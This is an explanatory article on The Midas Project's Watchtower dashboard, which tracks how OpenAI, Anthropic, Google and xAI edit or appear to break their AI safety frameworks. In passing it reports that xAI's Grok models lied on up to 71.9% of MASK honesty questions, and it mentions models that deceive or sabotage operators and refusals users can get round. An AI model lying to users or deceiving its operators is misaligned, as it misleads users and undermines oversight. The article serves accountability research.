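# Watchtower: The Midas Project's Tracker of AI Companies' Policy Changes

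## What Watchtower records and why company policies are monitored

Watchtower is a public dashboard that tracks the safety policies of major AI companies. The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded in 2024, runs it and uses it to record changes to the companies' published rules and pledges, and cases where a company appears to have broken them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Brittney Gallagher in the group's newsletter Model Republic, draws on five longer analyses from the dashboard, two on Anthropic and one each on OpenAI, Google and xAI.

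AI developers decide for themselves which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do about them, and they publish these policies on their own websites. Most of the policies were not legally binding when published. A company can replace a web page in minutes, and later visitors see only the new text, so anyone who wants to hold the company to the old text needs a saved copy.

### The Midas Project

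The Midas Project announced itself in June 2024 with a campaign against Cognition, a startup that develops autonomous coding agents. It complained that Cognition had told the public almost nothing about whether or how it would check its product for misuse, and called on the company to publish a safety policy based on evaluations. Cognition did publish an acceptable use policy, but this was much less than the campaign had asked for.

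Johnston brought the approach from his earlier work at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two organisations concerned with farmed animals. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* describes the group's work as applying animal-rights watchdog tactics to AI companies. It also covers a subpoena that OpenAI served on the group.

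In late 2024, Johnston wrote a funding appeal for The Midas Project as its only full-time employee. Volunteers helped, and the group had spent less than $25,000 since the summer. Its money came mainly from individual donors, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some institutional funders had told Johnston that the legal and reputational risk made such adversarial work hard for them to support. The appeal lists an unnamed "AI safety change monitoring platform" among the group's existing projects. The description fits Watchtower, which would mean the tracker began in the second half of 2024. Johnston also acknowledged that the group did not yet have a strong record of causing important changes at AI companies.

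So The Midas Project both keeps this record and campaigns for the companies in it to do more than they do. Its stake matters less when an entry reports that a sentence has vanished from a page, since anyone with access to a web archive can check. An entry that accuses a company of breaking its own rule rests partly on the group's reading of that rule, so a reader has reason to look up the company's reply.

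### The documents under watch

Usage policies, the most familiar of the documents, set out what customers may not do with a product. Companies revise them often, for commercial and legal reasons as well as for safety.

A safety framework covers the company's own conduct, naming the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and stating what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Google the Frontier Safety Framework and xAI the Risk Management Framework. Gallagher describes the original RSP as "if-then" commitments, under which the company puts a given safeguard in place or pauses if a model reaches a given capability. According to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing such documents in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time the survey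 appeared, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

The frameworks grew out of two rounds of voluntary public commitments, which had no legal force when the companies made them. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others accepted a list that the Biden White House had proposed. It included internal and external security tests before release and investment in cybersecurity to protect sensitive AI data, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), a report on one of The Midas Project's first widely noticed finds. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and agreed to adopt safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger specific countermeasures. Four more joined later. The deadline for adopting the frameworks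 was the next summit, in February 2025.

Several of the frameworks released for that deadline contained escape clauses. Johnston, who posts on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, pointed to two. Meta promised security measures for its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston objected that the Seoul text, as far as Johnston could recall, included no such conditions. The clauses also make monitoring harder, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act only when commercially practicable.

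Before Watchtower existed, people already disagreed about whether such promises could bind a company. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that frameworks like the RSP "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and suppliers of computing power who fund AI development will not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Johnston thought this far too strong and gave three reasons why a company might find a voluntary commitment hard to drop. Dropping it would look hypocritical to regulators, employees and partners. Large organisations build teams and habits around a procedure and then struggle to undo them. And a company that had used its safety practices to win customers or investors might face claims of deceptive advertising or even fraud, though Johnston offered this last point with "a grain of salt" and gave no examples.

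If the organisational habits work, they do so without outside monitoring. Legal liability and charges of hypocrisy depend on someone being able to show what the company used to promise, which is the reason for having a tracker. Johnston conceded in the same comment that the quality of companies' frameworks had not yet led to any public or political scrutiny, and said the group had taken on the job of changing that. By 2026 the organisation had become more pessimistic. Gallagher quotes the sentence Johnston had disputed as a prediction that came true.

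California has since begun regulating some of this material. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

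Large developers can now break the law by making a material change to a safety framework without disclosing it. The duty to publish and justify changes does not cover usage policies or the old White House pledges, which companies can still cut without notice. The law also leaves the substance of the framework to the company, which may weaken it as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason publicly. Gallagher counts this freedom to weaken frameworks among the three main gaps in the current rules, along with thin minimum standards and the lack of independent verification.

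### Establishing a silent edit

A silent edit is a change to a published policy or pledge that the company neither announces nor marks on the document. To identify one, an observer must compare two dated copies of the text line by line, search for any notice of the change, and judge whether the meaning changed.

In January 2025, Johnston examined OpenAI's changes to the system card for its reasoning model o1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI had released o1 with its card on December 5, 2024, and later revised both the web page and the PDF of the card. The new PDF acknowledged that outside testers had worked on a different version of the model from the one the public received. Johnston posted a full comparison of the old and new texts and complained that OpenAI had made the changes quietly, since the web page still gave December 5 as the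 date of its last update.

The dated copies come from the tracker's own regular visits to a page or from a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Each date records when a copy was captured, so the copies show only that a change happened between the last capture of the old text and the first capture of the new. If those captures are months apart, an observer can easily attribute the edit to the wrong event. In the o1 case, the window was unusually narrow. Archived copies showed one added section appearing between January 6 and 7, although a footnote in the PDF dated it to December 19, 2024. Both dates could be accurate if OpenAI wrote the section in December and posted it in January, but someone who read only the footnote would have been misled about when the section became public.

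Tracking software sometimes cannot load a page, which may then change without the log recording it. Johnston used changedetection.io, a program that revisits web pages and reports differences, and found that OpenAI's site was the only one among the large developers' that regularly blocked the program or asked for proof that the visitor was human. Changing the program's apparent location helped only somewhat. Johnston did not suspect OpenAI of aiming this at people who track its policies.

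Software compares the copies well, but it produces false alarms. ConductAtlas, a commercial monitoring service, logged a change to the safety policy of ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, after two links to social media accounts disappeared from the page's menu or footer (*ElevenLabs Safety Policy*, 2026). Text that moves causes worse trouble. When Twitter announced a policy on violent speech in early 2023, Fortune (2023) checked an archived copy from October 2021 and found that it already contained a version of the "zero tolerance" rule, and that another prohibition had moved from one section to another. An observer who compares single pages will report a moved passage as a deletion in one place and a new rule in the other.

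Confirming that a company gave no notice of a change is probably the easiest part to do badly, because the observer has to check everywhere the company might have announced it, including blog posts, customer emails, changelogs and footnotes. Notice is also a matter of degree. *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), a preliminary study by Open Terms Archive, a project that archives the terms of online services, starts from the observation that platforms often change their policies with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice, and sets out to classify the notice they do give. Calling the whole revision of the o1 card silent would be a slight overstatement. Its web page carried an outdated date, which counts as silence on any definition, but the PDF did mark the added section, with a date that Johnston had grounds to question.

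Software cannot settle whether a change in wording changes a policy's meaning. In late 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policies to bar "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional involved. Many people on social media took this for a new ban. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 reports that OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied that the terms had not changed in this respect and that the model would behave as before.

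An observer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a change that matters. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback from a page on its approach to safety, and modified three more. The service rated the change low in severity and neutral in direction. That may well be right, since the shortened page still mentioned internal evaluations and real-world feedback. But checking the rating requires reading the removed sentences to see exactly what they had committed OpenAI to.

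### From edited texts to broken rules

These records show what a document used to say. To show that a company broke a rule, an observer must also determine what the rule required, whether the situation it describes had arisen, and what the company then did. The company holds the evidence for the last two, which consists of test results and internal safeguards. Often the only public account of them is the system card, which the company also writes.

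The best-known accusation on Watchtower led to a dispute over a policy's wording. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread a passage, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. Both sides could consult the same text and the same system card. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

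Gallagher sorts the cases into companies that evade their rules, ignore them or change them. Comparing texts can show only the changes, which companies may announce. In February 2026, Anthropic openly published the third version of its RSP, which dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This was a far larger change than updating an old date on a web page, and Watchtower includes it, but a tracker limited to unannounced edits would have left it out.

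### Other trackers

The Midas Project also runs the Seoul Tracker, which grades each signatory of the Seoul commitments and went online when they fell due in February 2025. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, according to the group's press release, reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. A company that has published nothing can still receive a low grade, even though it has no text whose changes could be logged.

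Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 as an unfunded solo project. It scored AI companies against a list of what they ought to do about safety, and it also keeps a tracker of the commitments they have made. When a tracker records broken promises, a company that makes many specific commitments and breaks a few can look worse than one that made none, and other companies may conclude that vagueness is safer. Measuring companies against an outside standard guards against this.

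Automated monitors cover much more than Watchtower does. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows 59 AI platforms and lists when each change was detected, when it takes effect, its severity, its direction and the users affected. The severity ratings are more useful to a customer or a lawyer than to someone worried about dangerous models. An entry that opens with the renaming of xAI's terms of service to "SpaceXSI" is rated high, while the removal of OpenAI's sentences on safety testing is rated low. Watchtower's longer analyses take more time to produce and cover fewer companies, but they examine what a company had promised and whether it kept to it.

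A company can also change its policy in practice without changing the document, and comparing texts will not reveal this. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek over time on more than 400 social issues and tracks what they refuse to write about. The results included evidence of policy changes that the companies had not announced.

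## 2025: pledges removed from websites and safety frameworks rewritten

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both cut commitments from documents that outsiders were using to judge them. Anthropic removed a set of White House pledges from a web page without notice, while OpenAI announced a new safety framework with a list of changes. Anthropic also revised its own framework, with a public log and old versions kept online, but anyone who read only the log would have missed one important loss.

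### Anthropic's White House pledges

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, formerly called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", describes how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments. In early March 2025, The Midas Project wrote in posts on X that commitments Anthropic made to the Biden White House in July 2023 had disappeared from the page. People of Color in Tech reported on March 6 that the missing text included promises to share information about managing AI risks across the industry and to do research on bias and discrimination. The page still included commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

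Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread that this "isn't a change in substance", that it had caused some confusion, and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech took Clark to mean that the removal was unintentional, which goes slightly beyond his quoted words. The article also discussed the deletion alongside President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI and other companies' removal of diversity language from their websites. The timing is consistent with a political motive but is weak evidence of one, and Anthropic left up its pledges on sexual abuse images, which were also White House commitments.

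Clark's promise of a fix makes it unlikely that the text had just moved when Anthropic renamed the page. Both sides accepted that the pledges were gone from the page but disagreed about whether their absence meant anything.

Later versions of the hub support Clark's account fairly well. Anthropic (2025) ended its summary of the hub, last updated on August 28, with a list of eight sets of commitments, and the 2023 White House pledges are fourth. They had therefore returned within six months, but only in that list. Anthropic ends most sections of the hub with a line of "Related Commitments" naming the pledges that a practice serves, and none of those lines includes the 2023 pledges. It links its work on sharing risk information to a G7 code of conduct and two pledges made in Seoul, and its research on discriminatory outputs to the G7 code and one of the Seoul pledges. Anthropic (2026) still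 left the 2023 pledges out of these lines in July 2026.

Anthropic thus continued to describe work on both subjects that had disappeared, which supports Clark's claim about substance. But readers still cannot use the hub to check the White House pledges one by one. Watermarking, for example, was also on the 2023 list. In August 2025 Anthropic said that Claude did not produce images, which are what is usually watermarked, and that the company was continuing to explore the technology. By July 2026 it said instead that it was preparing to comply with the applicable laws by their deadlines. Neither version links watermarking to the company's 2023 pledge.

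The Midas Project clearly found this deletion. The press credited the group and its thread on X without mentioning Watchtower, though Watchtower may well have supplied the comparison. A co-founder responded publicly to the thread that the pledges still applied, and critics can now cite that statement whatever happens to the page.

### OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated April 15 and came out just before the company released its reasoning model o3. OpenAI disclosed the changes itself, explaining why it was revising the document and appending a change log of twelve items.

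One of those items removed persuasion from the framework. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It set the High level at a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and the Critical level at one that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would handle the risk through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, its published specification for model behavior, and investigations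 of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company would therefore stop testing for this risk before releasing a model.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Its explanation suggests that the problem is the definition of severe harm. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, where OpenAI called persuasion at the Critical level "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) supposed that the requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm had excluded persuasion. He objected that persuasion may be impossible to undo because the people persuaded would no longer want to undo it.

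A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, telling Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also accepts the removal, but expresses some worry about manipulation and deception. The difficulty of measuring persuasion seems the better argument for the change, though OpenAI did not give that reason for removing persuasion.

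Another new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that nothing OpenAI said about AI safety was "carved in stone".

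Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This reading has some basis, because the clause covers Critical capabilities. But the clause concerns the level of safeguards, and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

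Mowshowitz and AI Lab Watch both partly approved of the clause because OpenAI would have to use it in public. That also makes it easier to monitor than the escape clause in Google's framework. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted third party check the comparison. Otherwise two companies could each justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the other.

Mowshowitz also warned readers not to rely on the change log, which he called "incomplete." Comparing the two versions confirms this. The table lists four commitments that OpenAI dropped or weakened, and the log records none of them as a reduction.

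| Subject | First version, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown risks | A continual process to identify new categories of catastrophic risk | Periodic review of the tracked categories | No mention |
| Outside audits | Independent third parties will audit the evaluations | Third parties will evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted, when available and feasible | No mention |
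| Specially trained test versions | Tests include versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question | Fine-tuning appears as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release | "More detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before deployment, and at a chosen point in development if forecasts justify it | No mention |

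Fine-tuning means giving a model extra training, in this case to find out how much help a determined attacker could get from it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for dropping this requirement and wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI still tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, which partly substitutes for the dropped requirement.

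OpenAI's log begins with the words "Key changes include", so the company did not present it as complete. OpenAI also disclosed several reductions there, including the removal of persuasion and a lower priority for safety drills, which in 2023 it had planned to hold at least once a year. But a reader who relied on the log would not have learned that the promised independent audits had become discretionary.

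According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had ignored the promises on audits and fine-tuned versions while they were in force, which makes the new wording on audits weaker "but more honest". If so, the rewrite changed little about how OpenAI tested its models. But it did limit what a monitor could accuse the company of, because OpenAI can't break a promise it has withdrawn. Mowshowitz wanted unknown risks treated as a category before anyone had identified them, but AI Lab Watch was glad the rewrite dropped the idea, which it thought had never made sense.

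Several experts praised OpenAI on social media for publishing the update, according to Goldman and Kahn, citing improvements such as clearer risk categories. Adler, despite the criticism, was also glad that OpenAI had updated the framework. Mowshowitz found the biological and chemical thresholds stronger but still judged the new version a step backwards overall. AI Lab Watch called the framework's structure "clearly better" and welcomed the attention to misalignment, the danger that a model deceives or sabotages its operators. The first version had only one sentence on this. The second also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it drops a poor method of checking safeguards. OpenAI had planned to repeat its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but a model that refuses a plain request may still comply when a user knows how to get round the refusal.

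The wording of these improvements was vague. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not define "sufficiently." AI Lab Watch noted that only High capability in cybersecurity clearly triggered misalignment safeguards, and that even then the rule might apply only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The same uncertainty came up again in the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

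The people who identified the gaps in the change log worked from OpenAI's own published texts, and none of them credited Watchtower.

### Anthropic's policy before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's RSP groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. The 2023 version classified the company's models at the time as ASL-2 and set out ASL-3. In it, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know in advance what to look for next.

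In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, which it applied because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. By then the policy no longer contained the 2023 promise. When a journalist asked about it, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that the current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4.

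Anthropic's version history partly supports that answer. The entry for March 31, 2025 describes thresholds that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, including a new one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and the 2025 policy did not set these out in comparable detail. Arguably, the promise was not yet due, since Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution and had not determined that the model required it, but tests prepared in advance are most useful when a company is unsure how dangerous its model is.

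In the same March entry, Anthropic announces a general commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it moves to a new set of safeguards. This appears to replace the older promise, but Anthropic does not mention a replacement in the entry. It did discuss the change in a marked-up comparison linked from the page, and it has kept every full version online. Anthropic disclosed far more here than it did about the White House pledges, but only readers who opened the comparison would have learned that the older promise was gone.

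On May 14, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, meaning people inside the company who were both highly skilled and under a government's influence. Version 2.2 excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who stole the weights for money, with no government involved.

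Anthropic gave both the old and the new scope in its log, and published a marked-up comparison of this version too. It called the change "a minor revision", which is hard to accept for a rule about people who already have access to the company's systems. The timing suggests that Anthropic doubted it could meet the original standard for Opus 4, although it may only have been correcting a footnote that never matched its plans. The log entry gives no reason and refers readers to the policy's changelog. Anthropic had explained more in October 2024, when it reported in the log that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

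Others brought both 2025 changes to public attention. The journalist reported the dropped promise on the day Opus 4 came out, and online commenters soon pointed to the weaker security rule. The Midas Project published its critique of the RSP about two months later, in July.

Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could rewrite its commitments at any time. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. As the spokesperson described it, this process requires no minimum interval between weakening a requirement and releasing a model that would have had to meet it.

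## Early 2026: Google, xAI and Anthropic measured against their own rules

Most of the 2025 cases came from comparing two versions of a policy. By early 2026 The Midas Project was also publishing cases in which a company appeared to have acted against a policy it had not changed. Evidence for such cases had become easier to find because Google and xAI had each published a new version of their framework in the second half of 2025, and both reported test results in their system cards, which they call model cards. The Midas Project also questioned Google directly, and the answers became part of the Google case.

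### Google's Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use extra computing power on a hard question before answering. Google released a major update to it on February 12, 2026. The launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had scored 31.1%. The post mentions neither a new underlying model nor any safety tests.

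Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first deploys the model outside the company, and assesses a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The assessment estimates how close the model is to a set of Critical Capability Levels, the points at which it could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google decides from its own evaluations and benchmarks whether an increase is material. It need not repeat the steps of an assessment if an earlier one is "still appropriate".

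As Gallagher presents Watchtower's case, a score that more than doubles should have triggered this rule. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 31.1% is the score of Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think, but other scores also rose sharply. In the table that accompanies Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the competitive programming rating rises from 2512 to 3455, and the score on the 2025 International Math Olympiad rises from 14.3% to 81.5%. Only the score on a test of reasoning about images and text barely changed.

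The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the updated Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that these showed the model was "safe to launch". Seven days after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own system card. Watchtower inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

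Google has since confirmed this. In its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results, and it now lists the 84.6% under the name Gemini 3.1 Deep Think. The first reply was therefore wrong on the most important point. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, so about 46 of the 53.5 points gained came from the new model and the rest from the extra computation.

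According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, Google corrected its first statement and then said the framework did not strictly require new tests for the update, though it had run some and would share them soon. The commentary calls both this position and the delay "unacceptable". It also quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that companies have little reason to disclose risks if those that publish nothing escape scrutiny.

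When people still believed that Deep Think ran on the old model, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the critics were focused on the wrong issue. Brown said that a model's capability depends on how much computation the user pays for, so anyone willing to build the right software around an existing model and spend enough could already go well beyond Deep Think. Companies should therefore test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation, and a new mode would then change little. This is a good criticism of safety frameworks in general, most of which date from around 2023, before extra computation at the time of use made so much difference. But it no longer defends Google, because the underlying model turned out to be new.

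Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the framework, carried out mainly in Deep Think mode. The model did not reach any Critical Capability Level. In cybersecurity it passed the alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think mode did not make it more dangerous in that area. But the model averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human experts, up from 1.04. It also solved three tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. These results support Google's claim that the update was safe to launch, but they weaken the case that the assessment of the older model still sufficed.

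The date of Google's tests remains unknown. The card is dated February 2026, without a day. If Google finished the tests before February 12, it followed the rule but gave The Midas Project a false explanation and published the results late. If it finished them afterwards, it broke the rule. The framework section containing the rule sets no publication deadline, so the seven days without a system card do not prove a violation.

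Google revised the framework two months later. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, the revision adds "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful capabilities. Google had to make this judgement in February, though it may have planned the addition before anyone complained.

### xAI's limit on lying

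xAI's rule was easier to apply because it contained a number. The draft framework that xAI (2025) published in February 2025 covered only future models "not currently in development", and Gallagher describes it as mostly placeholders. xAI promised an update within three months and took six. The finished Risk Management Framework, which xAI (2025) dated August 20, was thus also six months late for the Seoul deadline. In it the company made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

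MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure. The tester gives the model a scenario with an incentive to lie, then asks about the same matter in a separate scenario to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies, and the honesty score is 1 minus that rate, so a model that dodges a question, or has no settled belief about it, counts as honest.

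Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI wrote that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and the company did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. It also said the model was less capable than Grok 4, its main model at the time, in areas such as biology and hacking. It suggested that the high rate might come partly from safety training that taught the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests.

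xAI did not mention the limit in the card, but Gallagher takes xAI to be arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. The framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use this one for general chat, which is why it ran the MASK test. Gallagher also objects that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

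xAI did have a better defence available. In the last section of the framework it says that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. But its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that it gives to trusted parties who would use it for defence, whereas it sold Grok Code Fast 1 through partners and its business service. Of the three companies' cases, this is the clearest violation, and it rests entirely on two documents that xAI published within a week of each other.

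Others noticed before Watchtower did. AI Lab Watch criticised the framework in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and a coda to the LessWrong copy of that post pointed out the 71.9% and said that xAI had not directly acknowledged a violation. The press took it up about a month later, when Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* in the week California's governor signed SB 53.

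xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a "dishonesty rate" of 0.49 for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which means the model lied on 49% of the questions and had an honesty rate of 51%. Gallagher instead writes that xAI went on to release the model "with an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". An honesty rate of 49% would mean a dishonesty rate of 51% and a second violation.

Grok 4.1 Thinking only just met the limit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 49% is hardly distinguishable from 50%. xAI wrote in the card that training the model to be honest reduced its lying, but the new model still lied more often than Grok 4. The company also disclosed that, because of an error, the refusal results in earlier cards came only from English prompts, although the test was supposed to cover several languages. Outsiders who rely on a company's own figures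 are unlikely to catch such a mistake.

| Model | Date of card | MASK dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1, without extended reasoning | November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified MASK |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | April 2026 | No result |

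The much lower rate in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) may be a real improvement, but xAI used "a modified version" of the MASK test and did not explain what it had changed. MASK's instructions interfere with the ones each copy receives when several copies of the model work together. xAI therefore gave no result for that mode, so it released the mode without showing that it met the limit.

By then the limit had some legal weight. In December 2025 xAI (2025) rewrote its framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the MASK rule word for word. xAI (2026) dropped the rule in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. The new framework says that xAI will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", which it decides by weighing test results, safeguards and other evidence. The section on acceptable risk contains no dishonesty rate or other numerical limit.

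The old limit was a weak safeguard. It allowed a model to lie on almost half the questions, and AI Lab Watch argued that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The new framework is more thorough in some ways, with a full risk assessment at least once a year. But the old rule was easier to check, since anyone with xAI's two documents could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed it. Under the new one, an outsider would have to show that xAI's overall judgement was wrong, and xAI holds most of the evidence.

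### Anthropic's two frameworks

Watchtower also criticizes Anthropic, but does not accuse it of breaking a rule in either of its two entries on the company. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its RSP was already what Gallagher calls the strongest safety commitment of any frontier AI company. Just before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the RSP. It sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the RSP, which remained voluntary.

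This was legal, because SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains. Gallagher gives no explanation from Anthropic for the second document. One likely reason is that the law penalises companies for breaking the frameworks they publish, so demanding promises carry more legal risk than modest ones. That is as much a weakness in the law as a fault of Anthropic's. Still, xAI used a single framework for the same purpose and kept its numerical limit in it for six months, so a separate, thinner document was not the only way to comply.

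In February 2026, Anthropic released RSP 3.0, which dropped the old commitment to pause development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* instead describes the dropped commitment as one never to release catastrophically harmful AI, and says that the new policy relies on voluntary restraint. After this change, neither the legally enforceable document nor the voluntary one contained an unconditional promise to stop.

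Anthropic defended the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP, said that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's own employees found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company could have been forced into a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, Anthropic also argued that if it alone kept to stricter commitments, it would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk.

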